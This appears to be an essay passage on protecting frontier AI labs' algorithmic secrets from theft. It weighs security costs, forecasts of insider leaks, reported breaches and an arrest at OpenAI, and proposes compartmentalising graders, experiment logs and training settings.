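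Security that slows a company's progress by 10% sets it back 1.2 months a year. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, that delay is worthwhile only if the security lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points. If the thief would need three months to port the code, the theft would close only half the gap, and the security would have to lower the chance by at least 40 points. A company that thinks its yearly risk is 10% should therefore look for protections that slow its work less, or apply the most disruptive ones to only a few people.

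### Counting secrets in kilobytes

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 measures secrets by how much text a thief would need. He imagines ranking everything a company learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes of code or prose. A company reaches a given security level if there is a 95% chance that no more than 1 kilobyte of this text leaks to the matching class of attacker. In English prose, 10 kilobytes is about 1,700 words, and 1 kilobyte is a longish paragraph.

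Dean compares this with stealing a model's weights, which he puts at 2 terabytes a month, and says the secrets need around a million times less data. In fact, 2 terabytes is about two billion times as much as 1 kilobyte, which strengthens his argument that secrets are harder to guard than weights. A company can slow the theft of weights by limiting how much data leaves its buildings, but no practical limit would keep a paragraph of text from getting out.

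He estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to such secrets, and expected about 2,000 through 2026. He guessed that the share leaking them to a foreign power would peak at 1%, or about 20 people, based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. He forecast that companies would cut access to about 200 people and then 100 during 2027, as AI systems took over more of the research. Even among 200, he thought there would probably be one spy or coerced employee.

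Some earlier evidence suggests that a few paragraphs can matter a great deal. The changes that raised ByteDance's AIME score from 30 to 50 would fit on a page. But the forecast counts only one month's discoveries, and a thief also needs older material to use them. A rival laboratory already has that material, but a small group that stole the month's best paragraph might not have the cluster, data or environments it refers to.

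The ranking is also hard to make in advance. A company listing its most useful 10 kilobytes of code in 2017 would probably have included PPO's clipping and left out the reward scaling, which Engstrom and colleagues' study later showed to be important.

### Who could read OpenAI's code

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, according to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Some employees had complained to executives and the board about security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about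 security.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the models' weights. Both accounts could be true, since most of a company's code could be in one place and its most valuable methods in another. Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI has separated them. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers had gained access to the shared repository in July. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

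In August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 3 November it announced another internal "security sprint" with outside testers from Cathedral Systems and more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws, as a post quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* shows. Days earlier, Cathedral Systems had claimed that it had reached internal Anthropic channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

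A criminal case drew attention to these complaints, though it doesn't concern code. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications, alleging that he hid a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the L.A. Times article *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). His attorney denies the suggestion of foreign involvement.

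No court has yet tested the charge. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that the complaint does not allege spying, though prosecutors said more charges might follow. A judge denied the engineer bail on 19 October but allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports the defence's claim that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was over.

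An earlier breach bears more directly on what a company should protect, because even a perfectly guarded code repository would not have prevented it. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum without entering the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI later said that the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company.

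### Whole repositories or a few ideas

Guarding a few ideas is easier than guarding everything. Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people at a company need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea. A company could vet and monitor those people closely while everyone else worked much as before.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a company can rely on this. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The company may also pick the wrong ideas, as the PPO example suggests. Much of the value of a framework or a set of graders lies in hundreds of small fixes that no one would list as breakthroughs.

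Locking up the whole repository protects those repairs, but it restricts access to a routine logging tool as tightly as access to the settings for the next flagship model. It also doesn't protect the chat messages and meetings where people explain what the code means. Engineers who can't read one another's programs will find fewer bugs, and fewer of them will have what Naur called the theory of the whole system.

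The ranking suggests that developers should give the strictest protection to graders they have repaired themselves and to records of large experiments, especially those that explain why something failed. Both rank near the top for every kind of thief, and a company can separate them from ordinary code without much rewriting. The current settings for large training runs and the kernels for unpublished designs deserve similar care until the company publishes them or moves on to new ones. Ordinary access controls are enough for common data tools, standard kernels and most of the evaluation harness, because these have good public substitutes.

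Most engineers can do their work without reading the full log of every large run, so this separation should slow work much less than compartments throughout the company would. It would hinder a pretraining researcher who wanted to learn from failures in reinforcement learning, but a company could approve and record such access case by case.

The same limits have to apply to AI assistants, because restricting who may open experiment logs protects very little if an assistant can read every log and answer questions from any employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access might reveal restricted material to someone who isn't cleared to see it. Alfozan allegedly used OpenAI's internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel.
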